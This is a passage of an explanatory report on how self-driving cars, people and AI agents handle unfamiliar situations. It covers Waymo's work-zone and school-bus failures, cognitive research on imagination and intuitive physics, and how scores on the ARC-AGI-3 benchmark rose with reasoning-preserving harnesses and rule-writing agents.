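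Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. Waymo updated the software late in 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations came after it.

These repeated failures give some support to the claim that adding scenarios does not produce flexible understanding. Work zones were a known category, Waymo had strong reasons to get them right, and its separate onboard check did not prevent the autumn entries. But the support is limited because the filings do not show whether the updates involved more simulated scenarios, hand-written rules or better maps. The autumn entries may also have had a different cause from those in May, just as those in May differed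 from the ones in Phoenix. If so, Waymo may have fixed each fault it found and then run into another.

Five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. The rule of three assumes that events are independent, which these clearly were not. A fleet can drive many miles without error while no awkward closure is in place, then make the same mistake several times in a day. Shared software also has an advantage, because a correction can reach every car within days or weeks.

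### Comparison with human drivers

Even so, Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure from September 2026 that Rivers repeats. In an earlier and more detailed analysis, Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians (Kusano et al., 2025).

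These large differences are strong evidence that a system trained heavily in simulation can handle the ordinary dangers of city streets. They are much weaker evidence of how it handles rare situations. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so crash rates do not include them. Waymo only began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, and most of its miles probably come from slower roads. It can also withdraw its cars in bad weather, as it did after the flood. This is a sensible precaution, but it removes difficult conditions from the company's record while people keep driving in them.

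Human drivers are also unreliable in floods. Ashley and Ashley (2008), in *Flood Fatalities in the United States*, counted 4,586 flood deaths from 1959 to 2005 and found that about 63% were related to vehicles, or roughly 60 a year. The National Weather Service has run a "Turn Around Don't Drown" campaign for two decades because drivers so often see the water and keep going, much as the Waymo car did.

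The crash record cannot show whether human drivers or Waymo's cars handle flooded roads better. Americans now drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so 60 flood deaths a year would be about 2 per 100 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have an expected 0.004 flood deaths over Waymo's 200 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo would need to drive about 150 billion miles without such a death to show that its cars do no worse.

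Death counts also leave out everyone who turned round or got through safely, so they do not measure how often people make the right decision when they reach floodwater. A more informative comparison would test human drivers and Waymo's software on the same simulated floods, with different depths and speed limits, and count how often each stopped.

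## How people imagine outcomes they have not met

A driver who turns round at a flooded road has probably never had a car swept away, but can still picture what the water would do. Cognitive scientists have proposed several mechanisms for this ability and built some of them into computer models to compare the models' choices with people's.

### Recombining memories

In 2007 Schacter and Addis argued that people imagine the future with largely the same mental processes they use to remember the past. The future never repeats the past exactly, so a memory that lets people recombine parts of past events is more useful for planning than a faithful recording. Someone picturing a first day at a new job might place a remembered colleague in a remembered office where that colleague never worked. Schacter and Addis call this idea the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis.

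Some of the evidence comes from the brain. *Effect of situation similarity on younger and older adults' episodic simulation* explains that remembering and imagining largely involve the same regions, and that damage to the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, impairs both. Older adults also give fewer specific details than younger adults when remembering or imagining. According to *Time in mind*, the hypothesis could explain why memory is so unreliable, because a system suited to recombining details is less suited to reproducing them exactly.

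This evidence shows that the two abilities are closely linked, but not that recombination links them. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* points out that the hypothesis does not explain why patients with hippocampal damage also have great difficulty finding their way around. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Episodic Future Thinking* describes a related idea, that people build scenes out of objects and the spatial relations between them when remembering or imagining. That would fit the navigation problems better.

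Other work, such as *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past*, puts more weight on general knowledge. The driver at the flood may know from a news report that moving water can carry a car away, and could not get that fact by rearranging personal memories. Recombining memories also produces only a scene, so the driver still has to work out what would happen next.

### Simulating physics

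Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, propose that people predict physical events with something like the physics engine of a video game. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, a person would do the following:

1. Form a rough idea of where each block is and how heavy it is.
2. Move the blocks forward in short time steps according to approximate physical rules.
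3. Repeat this a few times with slightly different positions and forces, to allow for errors in what they see.
4. Average the results.

For $K$ simulated runs of a ten-block tower, the judgement $J$ is the average share of blocks that fall:

$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{blocks that fall in run } k}{10}$$

In the first of five experiments, 13 people rated how likely each of 60 towers was to fall. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the model's, but at only 0.64 with a simulation that used the exact positions of the blocks. People were right about 66% of the time. One tower was delicately balanced and would have stood, but people rated it among the least stable. The model made the same mistake, because almost any slight change to the tower would have made it collapse.

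The participants did not seem to learn this skill during the experiment. Practice made no measurable difference, and a new group that never found out whether the towers fell gave almost the same ratings. The model also predicted people's judgements of less familiar scenes. In the last experiment, ten people judged whether red or yellow blocks were more likely to fall off a table if something bumped the table. The blocks varied in shape and arrangement, and some tables had obstacles at the edges. People's judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's predictions, or 0.86 when people knew the direction of the bump. An alternative model that used only features such as the height of a stack did worse in all the experiments. Battaglia and colleagues estimate that each judgement relied on only three to seven simulated runs.

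Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, accept that people sometimes simulate, but argue that simulation is at most a small part of physical reasoning. For example, people draw badly wrong paths for the weight of a swinging pendulum after its string is cut, yet they are much more accurate when they place a bucket to catch it. If they used one physics engine for both tasks, their predictions should agree. In another experiment, people predicted which of two targets a bouncing ball would reach first. When the layout forced the ball to pass one target before the other, people knew the answer much earlier than a simulation model predicted, so they had probably reasoned from the layout.

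Another of their examples favours simulation. Two glasses of the same height, one narrow and one wide, contain water to the same level, and the question is which has to tilt further before it pours. Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong. People who imagined tilting them did much better. (The answer is the narrow glass.)

*A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* leaves open whether people predict physical events by running simulations or by applying general rules. Either method could work for an arrangement of objects that a person has never seen, provided the rules are general enough.

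### Choosing which possibilities to consider

People can simulate only a few of the actions possible at any moment. TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible* gives the example of someone whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. They immediately think of calling a friend or a taxi, but not of hijacking the next car. Phillips, Morris and Cushman reviewed research on this in *How We Know What Not To Think* (2019) and concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely to occur and generally valuable.

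In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues suggest that people choose actions in two stages. First, a few actions come to mind based on how well they have worked in the past, which people recall with almost no effort. Then people think carefully about how well each one suits the present situation.

A calculation shows why this would be efficient. Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions, evaluating one takes 1 unit of time, carrying one out takes 25, and 1,025 units are available. Someone who evaluates every action has time to carry out only the best one, once, while someone who acts purely from habit can act 41 times but will often choose badly. In simulations where past value was an imperfect guide to present value, agents did best when they evaluated between 2 and 12 of the actions with the best records.

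Morris and colleagues tested the idea in nine experiments with 3,972 people. In one, people had 30 seconds to choose a dinner for the evening after dental surgery, when they had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. They then listed every food they had thought of. They rated 66% of these foods above the midpoint for how much they usually liked them, but only 49% above the midpoint for how well they suited the occasion. People therefore tended to think of foods they usually liked, even when those foods were a poor choice.

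Past value is probably not the only influence on what comes to mind. Nautilus' *Why did that come to mind* reports that Mills and Phillips ran seven experiments with more than 2,000 people on categories such as zoo animals and kitchen appliances, and found a more complicated pattern. For example, when people think of crimes, murder comes to mind more readily than jaywalking, which is very unlikely to be because they value it.

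### The Virtual Tools game

Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) studied simulation and the choice of actions together in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*. In their Virtual Tools game, a player must get a red object into a green area by placing one of three oddly shaped tools somewhere in the scene. The objects then move under gravity, and the player can only watch. If the attempt fails, the scene resets. One level might require a catapult and another a support for a tilting platform.

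The team recruited 94 people, who each tried 14 levels and could give up on a level after two minutes. On average they solved 81% of the levels and made 4.5 attempts at each. Everyone solved the easiest level, and 69% of players failed to solve the hardest.

Allen and colleagues then built a model of how people might do this:

1. The model picks a movable object and considers placing a tool above or below it.
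2. It simulates the result four times, with random errors in how objects collide.
3. It gives the action a score, $r = 1 - \bar{d}/d_0$. Here $\bar{d}$ is how close the red object gets to the green area, averaged over the simulations, and $d_0$ is how close it would get with no tool.
4. If the score is high enough, the model tries the action in the game. If several proposals in a row score badly, it tries the best of them.
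5. Results from both simulated and real attempts change which actions it considers next.

The model averaged 4.24 attempts per level, close to the human figure, and the levels that were hard for it were mostly hard for people too. Removing the initial focus on objects, the simulation or the updating made it significantly worse at matching people. The model also predicted how well 50 other people would do on ten new levels, without adjustment.

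The team compared this with a deep reinforcement learning agent that used a neural network instead of the simulation. The agent trained on 4,500 randomly generated levels and could also update its choices during the test, but it solved levels barely more often than chance. Allen and colleagues infer that an agent cannot easily learn a general policy by playing many similar levels.

That conclusion is too broad for a test of one agent. In some Procgen games, agents needed more than twice as many training levels before they generalised well. The successful model also began with a physics engine much like the one that ran the game. The experiment shows how useful such an engine is, but not whether a different learner could acquire one from practice.

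People also have abilities that the model lacks. On one level, a tool exactly fitted a hole in the scene. Many people noticed this quickly, but the model solved the level only 10% of the time. On another level, the player first had to launch a ball over a barrier, a step that people can find by working backwards from the goal. The model, which works only forwards, solved that level 8% of the time.

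### Inferring the rules of a game

In Virtual Tools, players already know roughly how objects fall and collide. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compares 300 people with several computer agents on 90 simple video games whose rules the players had to discover. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours differed from player to player, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by sight. Players were told only which keyboard keys to use and that they had to work out how each game functioned.

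The team's own agent, EMPA, learns a game's rules as a short program. The program specifies how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and how the player wins or loses. With only ten types of object there are already more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible programs. EMPA judges a program, $\theta$, by how well it predicts what has happened so far:

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\,p(\theta)$$

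Here $s$ is the sequence of game states and $a$ is the sequence of actions. The prior probability, $p(\theta)$, is the same for every program. EMPA explores by planning to bring together types of object that it has not yet seen touch. It uses the most probable program to predict the results of its actions.

To compare players, the team multiplied the share of a game's levels that a player won by the number of levels won per step:

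$$\kappa = \frac{w}{L} \times \frac{w}{n}$$

Here $w$ is the number of levels won, $L$ the number in the game and $n$ the number of steps. Someone who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, and someone who wins only two in as many steps scores 0.0008. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human average in 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people in about two thirds of them. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent, DDQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In one game, the player has to push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA solved all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps, whereas DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two and never solved the others.

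EMPA had a large advantage because it received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and it searched for rules in the same programming language that the games were written in. It assumes that objects interact only by touching, so it could not have represented a rule that let them affect each other at a distance. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not work as well in environments that do not match the agent's possible models. They also do not offer DDQN as a serious account of human learning, since it starts with no knowledge of objects.

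### What people bring to a new game

People also rely on what they already know. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much. In their game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, and takes a key to a door. The team changed how the game looked without changing its layout or goal, and gave each version to a different group of 120 people. They also made one version in which the ladders looked normal but worked differently.

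| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the fourth row, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
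| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key or a spike looks like helped people, but broader expectations mattered more. People did worst when they could not tell objects from their surroundings or could not assume that things that look alike behave alike. With all the cues hidden, they moved about almost at random. Many gave up before finishing, so the average time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty.

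The changes might have made the images harder to process. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar alterations. Its performance hardly changed, except that it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. This may be because its type of neural network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patterns alike.

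Even with unfamiliar graphics, people needed far fewer key presses than the agent. In the same smaller game, they needed about 3,000 with ordinary graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million in both versions. This is consistent with Tsividis and colleagues' result, because their plain blocks still stood out from the background and blocks of the same type shared a colour. People also still knew that things fall and that games have goals.

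### Where human imagination falls short

Prior knowledge can also stop people from looking for alternatives. Dubey and colleagues made a game with a robot, a princess and several rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Like the CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level, the players followed a rule that had always worked before.

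Invention also follows familiar patterns. Ward (1994) asked people to draw animals from a distant planet, and most of the creatures had features typical of Earth animals, such as eyes, legs and matching left and right sides. In a later, similar experiment, 45 of 71 students named particular Earth animals that had influenced their drawings. These were mostly animals that came readily to mind when other students listed as many as they could. Ward called this tendency structured imagination, and researchers have also found it in science fiction authors and design engineers.

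People may be able to imagine stranger creatures than the ones they drew. Eyes and legs would be useful on any planet with light and solid ground, and a student in a psychology experiment has little reason to spend hours on an alien. But the tendency persisted when the instructions told people to use their wildest imagination or to make a creature wildly different from Earth animals.

People who plan for disasters make a similar mistake. Kates (1962), in *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management*, found that people seemed to prepare for losses no greater than those from floods they had recently experienced, even though a larger flood would be a more severe form of a hazard they knew well.

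People find new factors even harder to imagine. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, ending with a category for all other problems. Some people saw a version that left out branches covering a large share of the usual faults. They should have assigned that share to "other problems", but assigned only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics were not much better at noticing the omissions. An engineer who reviews a list of simulator variables may have the same difficulty.

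### A different kind of model or a longer training

Some researchers think that people, unlike most trained machines, model the world in terms of objects, causes and goals. Lake, Ullman and colleagues argue this in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). They conjecture that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could switch to a new goal with little or no further practice by using the same model of the game. Tsividis and colleagues give the example of a child who decides to lose as quickly as possible. On this view, more training scenarios are of little use to a machine that learns only which actions to take.

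The opposing view is that evolution and their own lives have already given people long and varied training, which experiments on "new" games ignore. Dubey and colleagues' results support this, since people were much slower when they could not apply what they knew. Research on how people invent examples also offers some support. In *A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation*, Jern and Kemp model how people think up new members of a category as sampling from probability distributions that represent what they know about it. A level generator also creates new examples by sampling, although programmers write its rules.

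A lifetime's experience is short by the standards of simulation. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 13 years, while the robot hand that learned to turn a Rubik's Cube used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. If training explains human flexibility, the explanation must lie in the variety of people's experience, in what they do with it, or in evolution. Infants provide some evidence for evolution. Dubey and colleagues cite research showing that babies as young as two months, who have had some time to learn but not much, expect objects to move as connected wholes. Babies cannot recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months.

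The two views are compatible, because one is about what people's models contain and the other is about where the models came from. Tsividis and colleagues hold a version of both, attributing the assumptions people bring to a game to evolution, development and culture while leaving open whether machines could learn them from experience. Richens and Everitt's theorem also supports this, since it ties robustness to causal knowledge regardless of how an agent was trained. So the fact that people have causal models is not evidence that varied training cannot produce them.

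But the human example does not show that simulated scenarios would be enough either. Evolution and childhood took place in the real world, where floods, notices and other people were present without anyone having to think of them.

In the experiments with Virtual Tools and EMPA, agents with a suitable model built in learned about as quickly as people, and the particular reinforcement learning agents tested without one did not. These results do not show that the model has to be built in. DeepMind's AdA learned through practice to adapt about as fast as people, but it is only a partial counterexample because its test tasks did no more than recombine familiar elements.

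A fairer test would use games that are as unfamiliar as possible to both the people and the machine. Dubey and colleagues' fully disguised game comes close for people, but it was too large for the learning agents of 2018 to solve, so there is no machine score to compare with the human time of 20 minutes. ARC-AGI-3 provides scores for both people and machines.

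## How AI agents and people compare in unfamiliar environments

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests in machine reasoning, released a set of puzzle games that are new to both people and AI agents. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The leading AI models scored almost nothing at first, but by November one of them had a perfect score. That is much better than most evidence from driving or older video games would have suggested, but the score depends on how the Foundation measures human performance, what the software around a model lets it remember, and what the model had learned before it saw the games.

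### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of environments, all built by human game designers, with no instructions, rules or stated goals. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a square, or undo the last move. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows the player roughly what the controls do, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

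The designers left out numbers, letters, pictures of recognisable objects such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They kept what they call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. This design is similar to the plain-block version of Dubey and colleagues' game.

The games also had to differ from one another. The Foundation checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Apart from the opening levels, random play was not supposed to win a level more than once in 10,000 tries.

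Anyone can play 25 of the games. The Foundation keeps another 110 hidden, using half to test commercial models and half for its annual contest. The hidden games are harder, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games. An agent that has practised on the public games is therefore likely to meet new factors in the hidden ones, as well as new combinations of familiar factors.

### The human baseline and the score

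Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level, and sent the other games back to their designers.

The launch announcement gives the human score as 100%, which means that some people can solve every game, not that a typical person can. For each level, the Foundation's baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the middle two counts if the number of people is even. Because this excludes people who gave up, the baseline represents a typical successful player.

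If $h$ is the baseline number of actions for a level and $a$ is the number the agent took, the agent's score for the level is:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}$$

If a person needs 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. An agent that takes 20 actions scores 25%. Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error heavily. The cap of 1.15 stops an agent that finds a shortcut on one level from making up for poor play on others. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for any length of time between them.

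Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, level $l$ has weight $l$, and the score for the whole game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels, $k$ out of $n$, that the agent completed:

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The overall score is the average over all games. In a game with five levels, this works out as follows:

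| What the agent does | Score for the game |
|---|---|
| Matches the human baseline on all five levels | 100% |
| Matches it on the first three levels, then gets stuck | 40% |
| Completes all five levels with twice as many actions | 25% |
| Completes all five levels with five times as many actions | 4% |

An agent could win every game and still score 4%, so the score is not a success rate. To save money, the Foundation stops a commercial model once it has taken five times the human number of actions on a level, so the agent that needed 100 actions would score zero in an official test.

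Most people would not score 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.26% to 100%

At launch, frontier AI scored 0.26%, according to the announcement. The table below shows how scores on the hidden games rose after that. Each model plays through a harness, the software that passes it the state of the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other kind of harness, which the Foundation calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves.

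| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four leading models at launch | March | 0.1–0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9 July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
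| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

The dates and most of the scores come from the Foundation. ARC Prize's *Results* confirms the 100% for GPT-6.2 but lists only one score per model and does not name the harness. The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the Foundation's end-of-year results. Faisal attributes the top scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to the provider adapter, so the Foundation's 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably also came from a provider adapter.

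TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. This comparison exaggerates the progress, but the best score on the standard harness still rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 81.2% in November.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had selected the games because people could solve them, so the selection, if anything, favoured people.

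### Why keeping earlier reasoning matters

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had completed Pokémon FireRed, a much longer game. The company's researchers watched the model play and found two problems with the harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping a record of past moves and brief notes but not the plans and discoveries behind them. It also discarded the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the record can hold at most 42 pictures. In a long game, the model would lose the moves from which it had worked out the rules.

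OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long, instead of having the beginning cut off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The higher score is not far below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester on the same games.

A model with fixed weights can adapt to a new game only by using the information still in its context. Removing its earlier reasoning from that context is like making the delivery robot forget that the floor is slippery a metre after testing it. The robot could spend more time testing the floor again, or it could carry on and skid.

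The Foundation's results for GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, reasoning preserved | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
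| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

On the standard harness, the model does much better if it reasons more before each move, probably because it has to reconstruct much of its understanding every time. The extra reasoning even lowers the total cost, since the model needs fewer moves. When the harness preserves the model's reasoning, extra effort makes hardly any difference. According to TNW, Astra still scored 96.7% with the reasoning effort set to none.

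For a comparison with people, the provider adapter seems the fairer choice. It preserves a model's reasoning without giving it information about any game, and the people at the test centre also remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The Foundation worried, with good reason, that other harnesses could give a model an unfair advantage. When it launched the test, it refused to use custom harnesses for official scores because they can contain their designers' own solutions. One harness, from a team at Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

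The standard harness is more useful for comparing models with one another, and the Foundation defended it on those grounds when OpenAI published its results. But it may not be neutral even for that purpose. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether the Foundation had connected to models through an older type of interface that lacked some features. The Foundation now reports both kinds of score.

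### Writing down the rules

The first agents to make progress relied mostly on informed guessing. In a 2025 trial contest on a handful of early games, the winning entry scored 12.58%. It trained a neural network during play to predict which actions would change the image, then tried those actions. The runner-up built a map of every state it had reached. Both explored as many actions as possible to find a winning sequence, which uses up a lot of moves.

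ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact symbolic model, with the mechanics written as logical rules, and made up its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Claude Opus 5 had already done something similar in July, translating games into algebraic notation and working out its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the model completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten.

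Writing down rules can save a player moves. In a game where pressing a key slides a red block until it hits a wall, a player who has written "red slides until blocked" can work out where the block will stop from any position, while a player who only remembers pictures knows what happened from the positions it has tried. The player with the rule can then compare long sequences of moves in its notes, where mistakes don't use up moves, and play only the best one. If the block unexpectedly stops in the middle of the floor, that player also knows which rule to correct.

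Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness called Schema that makes a model follow this procedure deliberately:

1. The model decides which squares form objects, and which of their properties and relations it needs to track.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action will change them.
3. It runs the program on the moves it has already made and corrects the program wherever the prediction was wrong.
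4. It plans inside the program, plays the plan in the real game, and revises the program and the plan if something unexpected happens.

Tsividis and colleagues' agent EMPA also learned games as programs, but the researchers supplied its rule language and list of objects. In Schema, the language model provides both.

With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% on the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Two Claude models together scored 98.98%. Zeng and colleagues did not change the models' weights, so Schema brought out an ability the models already had. The comparison somewhat overstates Schema's advantage, because they reran any game that scored below 80% with a stronger model or more reasoning effort and counted the better score.

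The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, and anyone designing a harness can study them. The Foundation does not accept scores on the public games as evidence of general ability. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

The Foundation's contest is a stricter test because the agents have no internet access and limited computing power. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry based on an openly available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card. Its agents test hypotheses about a game in short batches of actions. They keep files of confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remain available when the model's working memory fills up. The best version scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard.

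The list of failed hypotheses should help the agent avoid repeating wrong guesses, a problem Ghosh and colleagues found in standard reinforcement learning. If the agent has written down that the blue square is not an exit, for example, it has a reason to try something else.

The weights of Frieder's model were not trained on the test games, and the system had no separately learned policy for exploring. However, one of the two entries Frieder selected for the final results used weights from earlier reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the results to many design, training and computing choices together. The final ranking used other games, on which the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, Faisal reports. Fox and co-authors won first prize for research papers. Their agent keeps a complete history of what it has seen and done and searches it with code.

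### Practice, human text and small games

These results show that an AI agent can work out unfamiliar rules as efficiently as people, if efficiency is measured by the number of moves. People are still far ahead by other measures, such as cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games. Each human tester cost at most about $21 per game, including the bonus, since testers got through about nine games in a session.

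It is much less clear what produced the ability. All the models in the table had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including computer programs, descriptions of games, and accounts of how to test a hypothesis. The games contain no words, but an agent that writes down rules as code is drawing on that material. The same uncertainty applies to SIMA 2, which combined a pretrained language model with practice in games.

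Scenario-based training may also have contributed more than the models' developers have disclosed. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could prepare a model for the Foundation's two earlier tests, in which the player infers a rule from a few worked examples on a grid. The developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, has a program check the answers, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, the model would rarely meet a new one very different from those it had practised.

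The Foundation believes that this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, when given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Its instructions didn't mention colours or the name of the test, so its training data must have included the puzzles or descriptions of them.

Developers may have done the same with ARC-AGI-3, training models on imitations of the public games once those were available. The games would then have been more familiar to the models than to people, and the comparison would be weaker evidence that models can cope with the unknown. But the models' results would also be a success for scenario-based training. The hidden games mostly have different mechanics from the public ones, so practice on the imitations would have had to teach the models how to work out rules in general.

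Some evidence from the earlier puzzles suggests that finding rules does not require human text. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder of the two earlier tests. The winner of the 2025 contest scored about 24% on the hidden version. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the examples, and it scored 13.33% on the public version of the same test.

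Static puzzles don't test exploration, and a model that solves them well may still explore poorly. In the Foundation's table, Inkling 2 Small, a model released in November, scored 81.7% on the static ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. A good experiment would take one pretrained model, give some copies practice in varied interactive games and others none, and test them all on hidden games with the same harness.

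The games are also much more orderly than a street or an office building. ARC Prize stresses that they have a tightly bounded format, with deterministic and closed-ended mechanics and goals, and that it does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. The instructions for the standard harness include "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." An agent therefore knows that there is a goal, that a fairly small set of rules will explain what it sees, and that it will see when it has completed a level. It can also undo a move or restart a level.

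The delivery robot has no guarantee that the writing on a door matters, or that the reason for a locked entrance is visible. Experimenting could also be dangerous, since the most informative experiment for a car at a flooded road would be to drive into the water.

### Predicting as well as winning

A player can win a game by understanding only the rules that matter for winning. AutumnBench, an October 2025 test by Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, is designed to measure a fuller understanding. The player first explores a small grid world with no goal or score, then answers questions or completes tasks that it did not know about while exploring. The 129 questions and tasks, spread across 43 worlds, are of three types: filling in hidden parts of a sequence of pictures, planning how to reach a given state, and noticing when one of the world's rules has changed.

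One study compared 517 people with three leading AI models of the time, and the people did better. Giving the models more computing power helped in some environments but not others. The result is now weak evidence about current agents, because the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since risen from under 1% to 100%.

AutumnBench's design is still useful because it requires an agent to decide what is worth finding out without knowing what it will need. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent explores in order to win, so it can ignore anything that does not affect winning. AutumnBench is closer to the situation of a robot on its first day in a building. Detecting a changed rule is also a more direct test of the kind of causal knowledge that Richens and Everitt showed an agent needs to cope with changes to its environment.

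### Proofs that nobody had found

In ARC-AGI-3, the designers already know the rules and solutions, so an agent only has to rediscover them. Open problems in mathematics require a solution nobody has produced, and AI solved several famous ones in 2026.

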